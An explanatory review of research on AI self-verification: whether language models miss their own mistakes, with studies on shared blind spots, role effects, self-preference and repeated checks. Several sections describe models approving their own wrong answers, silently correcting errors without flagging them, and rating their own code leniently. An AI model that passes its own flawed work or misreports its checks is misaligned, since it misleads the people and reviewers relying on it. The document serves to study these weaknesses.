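# Do language models miss their own kinds of mistakes when they verify answers?

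## What it means for a language model to check its own mistakes

Self-verification means asking a language model whether an answer it produced is correct. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and people use them to solve mathematics problems, write software and answer factual questions. A model can also read an answer and give a verdict on it, usually faster and more cheaply than a person could.

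The practice rests on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, gives the example of an equation. Solving it may take several steps, but checking a proposed solution only requires substituting it back in. Many questions have no such shortcut. To check the answer "the left lung" to a question about an X-ray, the checker has to look at the image and more or less answer the question again. If the same model does both jobs, it judges a wrong answer with the same knowledge and habits that led to it.

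### Generators, verifiers and candidates

The generator is the model that produced the answer (some papers call it the "solver" or "writer"). The verifier is the model that judges whether the answer is correct, and a candidate is any single answer it judges. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) treat the generator as a function that turns a problem *x* into an answer *y*, and the verifier as a function that takes the pair (*x*, *y*) and returns 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". One model can fill both roles, which is called self-verification. In intra-family verification, the verifier judges answers from another model in its family, such as a smaller version of itself. In cross-family verification, the two models come from different families.

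The simplest use of a verifier is as a filter. The generator answers the same problem repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer, and the user receives that one. In Lu and colleagues' filtering experiments, the generator had up to ten attempts, and its last answer counted if the verifier rejected all ten.

Software companies use verifiers for code review. At OpenAI an automated reviewer examines every pull request, meaning every proposed change to a shared body of code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the company's code generator and its reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks". Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar system, a team of reviewing agents that the company runs on nearly every pull request, though a person still has to approve the change. The habit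 extends well beyond the AI companies, to judge by a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders on which Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported: 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

Some reviewers correct answers as well as judge them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewing model reads a draft program without running it and returns either the draft or a corrected version. The score therefore depends on both noticing that something is wrong and knowing how to fix it.

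The verifier's judgment and explanation also serve as feedback for the generator, which uses them to try again. An overlooked error does more damage here than in a single check, because the generator is told that its wrong answer was right. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five turns with the same model in both roles. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. The loop corrected 1.5% to 5.9%.

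### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it calls correct, and its false rejection rate is the share of right candidates that it calls incorrect. Many papers use the terms "false positive rate" and "false negative rate" instead, where "positive" means acceptance.

Neither rate means much alone, since a useless verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Accuracy can mislead too. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which measures how well models verify factual statements, notes that if only one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier must exceed 90% accuracy to improve on accepting everything. Developers can also partly choose the balance between the two errors. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, reasoning that programmers stop using a noisy tool.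 Prompts can have the opposite effect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate ones can make a model more inclined to find fault with correct code.

What a filter is worth depends on both rates and on the generator. Write *a* for the generator's accuracy, *T* for the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and *F* for its false acceptance rate. The verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is then

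precision = *aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts approaches this precision. Lu and colleagues call the improvement, precision minus *a*, the verifier gain. If the verifier accepts wrong candidates as readily as right ones, *T* equals *F*, precision equals *a*, and the gain is zero however many answers the generator produces.

All of these quantities depend on where the wrong candidates come from. On-policy candidates are ones that the verifying model itself generated. Off-policy candidates come from another model or a person, or contain errors that an experimenter planted. *The Future of Facts* illustrates why the source matters with a statement about the capital of France, where a verifier will reject "Banana" far more easily than "London". Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of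 code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced, with 150 planted errors in them. Even when Claude reviewed them, these texts count as off-policy for the question of whether a model sees its own mistakes, because Claude had not made the errors.

### A model that gets 1900 wrong

Suppose a model consistently answers as if 1900 were a leap year. It was not, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

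An experimenter shows this model ten wrong date calculations by others, each containing an arithmetic slip, such as the claim that 15 days separate 3 May from 17 May. The model redoes the sums, rejects eight and accepts two. Then the experimenter shows it ten wrong calculations of its own that rest on the false belief, such as the claim that two days separate 28 February 1900 from 1 March 1900. The model redoes this sum, counts a 29 February that did not exist that year, and gets two days again. It accepts nine of the ten. Under the same instructions, its false acceptance rate is 20% for the others' errors and 90% for its own.

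Suppose the model filters its own answers to twenty date questions. It got the ten about February 1900 wrong and the other ten right. It accepts nine of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones, so its precision is 50%, the same as its original accuracy, and the verifier gain is zero. If it caught its own errors as well as it catches other people's slips, it would accept only two wrong answers, for a precision of 82% and a verifier gain of 32 points. An engineer who had tested the verifier only on arithmetic slips would have expected that improvement.

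The false belief would also make the model reject correct answers. If someone else's answer gave the correct interval of one day, the model would probably mark it wrong.

The two sets differ in their kinds of error as well as their author, so the 70-point gap can't be attributed to authorship alone. Another model with the same false belief would write the same leap-year answers, and this verifier would presumably accept those as well. A real experiment shows that the rate can also vary widely when a verifier checks only other models' answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used one verifier, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, to check school mathematics answers from models of increasing size. The verifier's false acceptance rate was 12% for the smallest generator, which had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 55% for one with 14 billion.

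The own-error effect is a model's extra tendency to accept a wrong answer when it generated that answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient the model is as a verifier in general and how hard its errors are to catch. Measuring it requires a crossed design, in which every verifier judges the answers of every generator. Jin and colleagues report an effect of this kind in all six models they tested.

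### Liking one's own text is something else

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher, whether they are right or wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model to choose the better of two answers, one of them its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, did this with unlabelled answers to questions whose correct answers were known. They could therefore separate legitimate self-preference, where the model's own answer was correct, from harmful self-preference, where it was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model they used as a judge, chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons on 500 mathematics problems. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

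A model that favors its own wrong answer may partly be failing to see its own errors, but it need not be favoring the answer because it is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) points out that a model which got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of anyone's answers to it. The paper compares how the judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the extra favor shown to its own as self-preference. Roughly half of the earlier results re-examined this way lost their statistical significance.

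Some self-preference remains under better controls. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside models did, even when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly, which suggests that the models favor a certain kind of text more than they favor their own names. These results don't show whether the models would have noticed a mistake in those answers.

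A model can miss its own mistakes without preferring its own answers, or the reverse. One model might always rank a rival's terse answers above its own long-winded ones, yet still pass nine of its ten leap-year errors as correct. Another might favour its own phrasing when two answers are equally good, yet reject its own answer whenever it contains a false step. Rewriting all the answers in a neutral style might remove a bias toward familiar prose, but it would not correct a false belief that 1900 was a leap year, because the model would hold that belief however the answer was worded.

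Jin and colleagues therefore treat self-preference as a competing explanation and look at right answers as well as wrong ones. If a model generally prefers its own text, it should accept more of both, while a failure specific to errors should show up more strongly on the wrong answers. The test is sensible but imperfect, because a model's own right answers are, by construction, to questions it can handle. It may accept them more readily than other models' right answers even without self-preference.

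### Four explanations for a missed error

Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught a smaller share of the known bugs in code written by its underlying model than in code written by people. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify, and caution that the test covered only bugs people had already identified. At least four explanations could account for a result like this, and more than one may be true.

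- The generator and verifier share blind spots, kinds of error that a model both makes and fails to notice, because the same gap in knowledge or the same habit is at work in writing and in checking.
- The error's place in the conversation decides, so that a model lets an error pass when it appears as the model's own earlier turn and would catch the identical words in someone else's message (a role effect).
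- Some generators make errors that are hard for any verifier, as in *Hard2Verify* (2025), where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's mathematical answers.
- Most models make many of the same mistakes, a possibility that Song raises by citing an analysis in which two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The remedy depends on which of these explanations holds. If the model misses a mistake because of the earlier conversation, opening a new session is easy and solves the problem. If the blind spot is peculiar to one model, a different model can serve as verifier, unless it makes the same mistake. In that case, the check has to use something other than a language model, such as running the code. If the mistake is simply hard to detect, the obvious thing to try is a stronger verifier from any model family.

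A laboratory that tests its verifier on planted errors may publish the 20% figure when its users will face the 90% figure. For this reason, Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that the test set must consist of the generator's own errors. Han also considers a system that checks each answer several times and returns it only if every check accepts it. Suppose that half the candidates are right, and that the verifier accepts every right one and 30% of the wrong ones. If every wrong answer had the same 30% chance at each check, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be correct. If some errors are much easier to accept than others, with the same 30% average and a moderate correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same error, the figure falls to 95.3%, so about twenty times as many of the returned answers are wrong. This happens because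 the first check or two remove most of the arithmetic slips, and the errors that remain are mostly about leap years.

Practitioners already argue about whether a model can check its own work, mostly without the evidence that would settle it. When Anthropic released its review tool, one user quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that having Claude write the code and Claude review it "does not even meet minimum safety standard". In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) counted 51 occasions in personal logs when a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug on 29 of them. The logs do not include a fresh review by Claude of the same 51 changes, so it is unclear how many of those bugs Claude would have caught on a second review and how many needed a different model.

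## The view that a verifier shares its generator's blind spots

On this view, a model approves its own wrong answers because the gap or habit that caused them also affects how it checks them. If so, this should happen much less when the model can check an answer without working it out again.

The first evidence came from research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. Several early papers reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of these experiments had used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right. Without the key, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not properly judge their own reasoning, which is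 a broader failing than a blind spot. Accuracy can fall only if the model abandons right answers, so the drop is evidence that the model rejected correct answers, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers the model missed.

Newer models do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review and revise their answers without outside help, and average performance rose on every benchmark. The gain depended heavily on the task. DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 68% of its wrong answers on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A proposed answer to these can be checked just by plugging the values in. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the model corrected 17% of its wrong answers. Some of those corrections were probably luck, since a model that abandons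 one wrong option will sometimes land on the right one.

A year after Huang and colleagues' paper, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks with unusually easy checks. A list of politicians born in New York is one example, because the model can check the names one at a time. The bottleneck, they argued, was feedback: models could repair an answer once they had reliable criticism of it, but they could not supply the criticism themselves. The general verdict has not lasted, but the exception has. Across the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found that the gain from self-correction rose with how easy the answers were to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. (Two language models supplied the ratings of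 how easy they were.)

### Solving the problem a second time

Suppose a model solves 3*x* − 6 = 15 by moving the 6 across without changing its sign. It gets 3*x* = 9 and answers *x* = 3. When it checks that answer by putting 3 back into the equation, it gets 3 on the left instead of 15. The check catches the mistake because substitution doesn't require moving a term. Now suppose the same model answers that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1913. With nothing to substitute, the model can only try to recall the date again, and if it learned the wrong date, it will recall the same wrong date. A model that believes 1900 was a leap year has the same problem, even though its task looks like arithmetic.

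*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has a single correct answer, anything that can answer it can also verify an answer by solving the question again and comparing. This kind of verifier accepts a wrong answer exactly when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate for a particular error is the rate at which it repeats that error.

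This alone can produce an own-error effect. Suppose that a model, asked the same question many times, gives the right answer 30% of the time, one common wrong answer 60% of the time, and ten other wrong answers 1% of the time each. It then checks each answer by solving the question again and accepts the answer if the two match. It accepts the common error 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. The common error makes up six out of seven of its wrong answers, so it accepts about 52% of its own errors. Of the answers it accepts, 20% are correct, compared with 30% before filtering. If another model made only the rarer mistakes, this verifier would accept 1% of them, even though it checks every answer the same way, whichever model wrote it.

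Real verifiers have more information than a second attempt would, but they seem to behave partly like one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when a judge grades other models against its own answers, it passes the mistakes it shares with them. Jin and colleagues found that when models re-solved a problem with the candidate answer hidden, they repeated the original error in about 76% of cases.

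If a model checks a fact only by recalling it again, filtering its answers by its own scores should not improve its accuracy on factual questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write 128 answers to each question, score them, and keep those with the best scores. On a set of trivia questions, filtering changed the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point, although the largest model started at only 41%. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which can be checked just by looking for repeated digits, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. The smaller models gained almost nothing on sudoku, so the benefit also depends on whether the model can carry out the check.

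However, a model that has only partly learned a fact can apparently recognize it without being able to recall it. *The Future of Facts* describes experiments that trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models could verify a fact before they could produce it. The paper reports a similar pattern with real facts in GPT-5.4, a large commercial model. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

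This weakens the view without refuting it. The experimenters made up the altered scores, so it is unclear how many of its own wrong scores GPT-5.4 would have rejected. More reasoning effort also made little difference to how well the models produced or verified facts, as one would expect if they lacked the facts rather than the time to think. The view is harder to reconcile with what happened when facts changed. After training on an updated version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too. They would approve a mistake they no longer made, so producing and verifying answers can't rely on entirely the same knowledge.

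### Errors that a model repeats

If a verifier that solves the problem again accepts an error as often as it repeats it, the hardest errors for it to catch are the ones it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They take the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the likeliest next word, and then draw 15 more answers with some randomness. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 others mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error if even one differs. They counted both kinds on science and trivia questions, using nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

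Majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen, can't correct such errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. It can work well on other errors. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, voting over nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics from 77% to 88%.

Tan and colleagues tried four ways of detecting errors from the model's own signals. The simplest averages the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. In the second, a form of self-verification, they ask the model whether the answer is true and measure the probability it gives to "true". The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The fourth is a probe, a small separate network trained to predict errors from the model's internal states, which are the numbers it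 computes while processing the text.

The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Each is the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
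| Probe on the model's own states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Own probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail, because Tan and colleagues had selected these errors for having no variation to measure. The probability of the answer does worse for a similar reason, since a model that gives the same answer 16 times usually assigns it a high probability. The drop for asking the model is more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error allows a model to repeat an answer and then call it false when asked. The probe's drop suggests that a model is in much the same internal state when it makes one of these errors as when it is right. Still, 0.79 is well above chance, so the model's internal states hold some information about its errors that is not reflected in its verdicts.

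For the last row of the table, Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on its internal states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. They expected this to help because different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This supports the idea that blind spots belong to particular models, but the figure probably makes them look more model-specific than they are. Llama3.1-70B is five times as large and presumably knew many of the answers. Also, an error it made in 14 of 15 samples would not have counted as shared.

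The second model's size seems to matter more than its family. On the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B, again with science questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, and adding Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family, raised it to 0.869. The larger Qwen therefore does not fully share the 7B model's blind spot for these errors. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting ignored the 7B model's states altogether. With second models of only 3 billion parameters, the scores were 0.845 for a Llama and 0.836 for a Qwen. Changing family added about one point at either size, while moving to a much larger model added about three.

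### The mathematics of repeated checks

A natural remedy for an unreliable check is to repeat it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that writes proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems and accepts a proof only if the same model approves it five times in a row. Huang and Yang reason that if the verifier misses a serious error, running it a few more times will very likely catch it, which is true if the misses are random.

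Han's model of repeated checks covers the case where they are not. Each wrong answer has its own probability *a* of passing a single check. (This *a* is a property of one wrong answer, not the generator's accuracy.) If nothing else links the checks, that answer passes *k* of them with probability *a*ᵏ, and the share of all wrong answers that gets through is

share passing *k* checks = average of *a*ᵏ.

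With two or more checks, this is larger than the overall false acceptance rate (the average of *a*) raised to the *k*-th power, unless *a* is the same for every error.

Suppose that half of a model's errors are slips, which each check has a 5% chance of passing, and the other half are blind spots, which each check has a 95% chance of passing. Three checks would let through (0.95³ + 0.05³)/2, or about 43%, of the errors. If every error had the average 50% chance of passing each check, they would let through 0.5³, or 12.5%. The first check catches most of the slips, so 95% of the errors that reach the second check are blind spots, and the second check passes 90.5% of the errors it receives. After ten checks, 30% of the original errors would remain, compared with 0.1% if every error had the average chance.

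Some errors may have *a* = 1, meaning that the verifier never catches them. They put a ceiling on reliability. If *p* is the generator's accuracy, *c* is the share of errors with *a* = 1, and the verifier accepts every right answer, then the precision approaches

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

as the number of checks grows, and never exceeds it. If half the answers are right and a tenth of the errors always pass, the ceiling is 91%, however good the verifier is at catching the other nine tenths. If half the errors always pass, it is 67%. In the earlier example there is strictly no ceiling, since 0.95 is less than 1, but once the slips are gone it takes about 14 further checks to halve what remains.

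The ceiling on precision is hard to measure. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. With five verdicts per error, the two looked nearly identical, although the first could never exceed 91% precision and the second could in principle approach 100%. Telling them apart took fifty verdicts per error.

If the verifier also rejects some right answers, extra checks can lower precision. In one of Han's examples, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Precision rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then, most of the right answers have failed at least once, and the wrong answers that remain are ones the verifier rarely rejects.

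Planted errors can mislead a developer even when the verifier accepts them at the same rate as the generator's own errors. Suppose every planted error in a test set has *a* = 0.5. One check passes half of them, as in the example with slips and blind spots. Only 12.5% pass three checks, so the developer expects the same in use, but 43% of the generator's errors pass. To detect the blind spots, the developer needs a collection of the generator's real mistakes, with at least two verdicts on each. In the example, the verifier would accept the same error twice 45% of the time, compared with 25% if the checks were independent.

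Han has tested the method only on simulated data. The formulas also don't depend on why *a* is high, so an error that would fool any verifier produces the same curve as one that fools only the model that made it. Repeated checks can therefore reveal that a verifier has blind spots, but not whether it has them because it is also the generator.

### What would count against the view

Huang and Yang's results are hard to square with the view that a verifier always shares its generator's blind spots. Their system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 did all the writing and checking. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when they picked the best of 32 attempts, so they must have caught many of their own errors in the new system. However, Huang and Yang did not measure how many errors the verifier missed, and a written proof makes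 verification somewhat easier because the verifier can check each step without having to find the proof itself.

In *Hard2Verify*, the three models that wrote the solutions also judged each step of their own solutions. Their judgments were correct more often than their steps were. A verifier that approved every step would be correct only as often as the steps were, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones. They can therefore catch some of their own errors, though they might catch more of another model's.

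Other results would count more strongly against this view. If a miss were a role effect, which *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) examines, the model must have had the knowledge it needed, so a gap in knowledge couldn't explain the miss. If other models of similar ability accepted a generator's errors as readily as the generator did, the errors would be hard to catch or widely shared, and there would be no model-specific blind spot to explain. Evidence that models were as lenient toward their own errors on satisfiability problems as on trivia would weaken the case for the re-solving mechanism, because a model can check a satisfiability answer by plugging values into the formula, without repeating the search that went wrong.

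## The view that the error's place in the conversation decides

A model that writes "5 × 16 = 96" partway through a solution can almost certainly compute the right product. A rival explanation for why models approve their own mistakes is a role effect, in which the model would detect this error in someone else's message but accepts it in its own turn.

When a model reviews an answer in the same session where it wrote it, both shared blind spots and role effects would lead it to approve its own error. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to keep the error fixed and change only where it appears in the conversation.

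### Chat templates and role labels

A language model reads the whole conversation as one long text, with no separate record of who wrote what. A chat template turns the list of messages into that text. It marks where each message begins and ends and gives it a role label: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "tool" for the output of programs such as a calculator. Each model family has its own markers, and some templates lack one of these roles. Google's Gemma 3 has no tool role, according to *The Self-Correction Illusion*, and its template drops tool messages.

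Because the labels are part of the text, an experimenter can write anything into the assistant's turn and let the model continue from there, which researchers call prefilling. The same error can then appear as the model's own words or as someone else's. In ordinary use, an answer carries the assistant label if a person asks the model to check it in the same session, and appears in a user message if they paste it into a new one.

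Besides the label, the text itself can be a clue to authorship. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain Llama 3.1 70B was about each next word while it read its own answers and those of four other models. It was less uncertain when reading its own answers, even when they appeared in a user message, and the assistant label lowered its uncertainty further. Before its chat training, the same model processed its own text and other models' text in almost the same way. G. and Lindsey did not test whether lower uncertainty makes a model miss errors. But their result means that the label and the text's origin are separate variables, so an experiment that changes both at once can't show which one mattered.

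### The same error in two places

The best-known experiment of this kind is Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, the starting point for *The Self-Correction Illusion*. It consists of wrong answers to 286 one-step questions (such as "What letter comes after A?"), 1,313 school mathematics problems and 448 harder mathematics problems. The same wrong answer or step appears either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, where the model continues from it. Another language model judges whether the reply reaches the right answer.

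Tsui compares the two versions with a score called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = (accuracy on errors in the user's message − accuracy on errors in the model's turn) / accuracy on errors in the user's message.

A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors when they appear in the user's message, but only 20 when the same errors appear in its own turn, scores 75%. Despite its name, the score measures how much correction depends on whose turn contains the error. The models did not make these errors and might never make them.

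Across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering, the average score was 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy on each set and what happened when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
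| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

A gap in knowledge can't explain the first row. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected only 0.4% of the one-step errors in its own turn, and a model of that size can surely name the letter that follows A. The blind spot score needs some care, though, because it is a ratio. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18% of the harder errors in the user's message and 2% in its own turn. Its blind spot is therefore 89%, but moving the errors to the user's message would have fixed only 16 more answers in 100.

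Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error was still in the model's own turn, so the assistant label can't always prevent correction. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on mathematics. These words probably work because they often come before a change of mind in the text that models learn from. They might also lead a model to abandon correct answers, as GPT-4 did when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its work.

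Tsui traces the role effect to training data. Developers fine-tune chat models (train them further on selected examples) mostly on polished answers, in which the assistant seldom makes a mistake and then corrects it. To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school problems, the model now corrected 36% of errors in its own turn, up from 2%, and its blind-spot score fell from 97% to 35%. A small part of that drop came from its lower accuracy on errors in the user's message, which fell from 65% to 56%. Without that change, the score would still have fallen to 44%. More than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

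In another experiment, Tsui changed the model's internal states but not the text or the training. Tsui first found a direction in these states that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the model's turn. Then, while the model processed an error in its own turn, Tsui steered it by shifting its states along this direction, toward what they would be if the user had written the error. At the strongest setting, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 31% of the school errors, compared with 2% without steering, 3% with a shift in a random direction, and 65% when the error was in the user's message. Steering therefore closed about half of the gap between the two positions. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the model's states along this direction, so it must work mostly through a different mechanism.

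Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, had a small or negative blind spot. Qwen3-14B can run with or without reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, it corrected 12% of the errors in its own turn without reasoning and 84% with it. Adding "Wait" in the non-reasoning mode raised the correction rate to 87%. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor estimate for models that reason by default.

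The test also differs from self-verification, where a developer asks the model for a verdict on an answer. In the test, the model has to interrupt itself to correct an error in its own turn, but it can correct an error in the user's message by starting a new reply. A model that would not interrupt itself might still give a correct verdict when asked for one.

### Fixing an error without mentioning it

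*The Self-Correction Illusion* comes closer to verification, because the experimenters explicitly told models to audit their reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. They first inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's solution as one of its own thoughts. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it failed to correct the claim. Then they gave the audit instruction under five conditions. In the baseline, the claim appeared only among the model's thoughts. In each of the other four, an exact copy also appeared under another label: in a user message, in a user message beginning with "Wait", in a calculator's output, or in a block of the system message marked as memory.

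The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of the 12, at least one of the new labels significantly increased how often the model named the claim and rejected it. The best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points in those 10, and nine remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the other cases, the baseline was usually already high. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested separately on fewer problems, flagged the claim every time under every condition.

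These figures count how often models explicitly flagged an error, not how often they answered correctly. For the two large open models on mathematics problems, the experimenters also checked the final answers, and the two measures gave different results.

| Where the false claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B: flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: final answer right | Llama 3.3 70B: flagged | Llama 3.3 70B: final answer right |
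|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's thoughts | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| Also in a user message beginning "Wait" | 40% | 80% | 57% | 73% |
| Also in a plain user message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Also in a calculator's output | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Also in a memory block | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

In the baseline, Llama never mentioned the false claim but gave the right final answer 70% of the time, so it must have redone the calculation in those cases. None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, and Llama gave the fewest right answers under the label that produced the most flagging. Flagging still matters when a person or another program relies on the intermediate steps. But it is a poor measure of whether a verifier would accept a wrong answer, because a model that silently replaces a wrong number has, in a sense, caught it.

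The paper's explanation is that models have learned to respond to other people's assertions but not to treat a phrase in their own thoughts as something they can reject. It calls this missing property addressability. Two controls on Qwen2.5-72B support this explanation. Repeating the claim among the model's own thoughts raised flagging only from 17% to 23%, so repetition and a more recent position can't account for the 70% with a memory block. The best general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors also reached only 23%.

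Another control suggests that the role label matters less than the paper's conclusion implies. When the experimenters kept the copy in the system message but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense tag, flagging fell to 30%, close to the 33% achieved with plain brackets and no role label. For this model, the system role seems to have added nothing beyond setting the claim apart, and most of the gain came from the word "memory", which identified the kind of text. An outside source isn't always enough either, since Llama's flagging rate was 3% with a calculator's output.

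The role can affect final answers in other circumstances. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, a false claim among its own thoughts carried through to the final answer 83% of the time. The rate was at most 3% when the same claim was labelled as coming from an outside source, but telling the model to trust the memory block and not verify it raised this to 70%.

The experimenters kept only problems where the model had already failed, so we can't infer much from the gains about how common such failures are. They also did not relabel any true claims, so a model that objected to everything in a memory block would have scored 100%. A developer would need to know how many correct steps the model rejected.

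### Rating one's own code

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both right and wrong answers. Models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works. Models then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, either in the same turn that contained the patch, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch was in a user message. Separately, the experimenters varied whether the rating model or another model had written the patch.

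They measured the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same kind of score as in Tan and colleagues' comparison of error detectors. Here it is the probability that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random broken one, with ties counting as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding two points to every rating would not change it, as long as the scale had room. A drop means the model has become worse at telling working patches from broken ones.

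When models rated patches they had just written, AUROC was 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the following turn, against a comparison figure of 0.99. *Self-Attribution Bias* gives conflicting accounts of what the 0.99 measures. In one passage, the figure is for the model's own patches rated in a new conversation, which would make the drop an effect of role. In another, it is for a different model's patches shown in the rating model's own turn, which would make the drop an effect of origin. An online post about the study, with the same title, gives the second account. According to the caption of the graph that plots the ratings, GPT-5 rates its own code, and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code for comparison. If the 0.99 comes from those ratings, part of the drop could reflect a difference between GPT-5 and Claude as verifiers. The drop therefore doesn't cleanly measure the effect of either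 role or origin.

The study's comparison of many pairs of models is more informative. Each model rated patches by every model, with each patch shown both in a new conversation and in the rating model's own turn. Moving a patch into the model's own turn raised the rating mainly when that model had written the patch, and usually made little difference otherwise. In a new conversation, models were hardly more lenient toward their own patches than toward others', according to a reply from the researchers below the post. Leniency thus seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the patch appears in its own turn.

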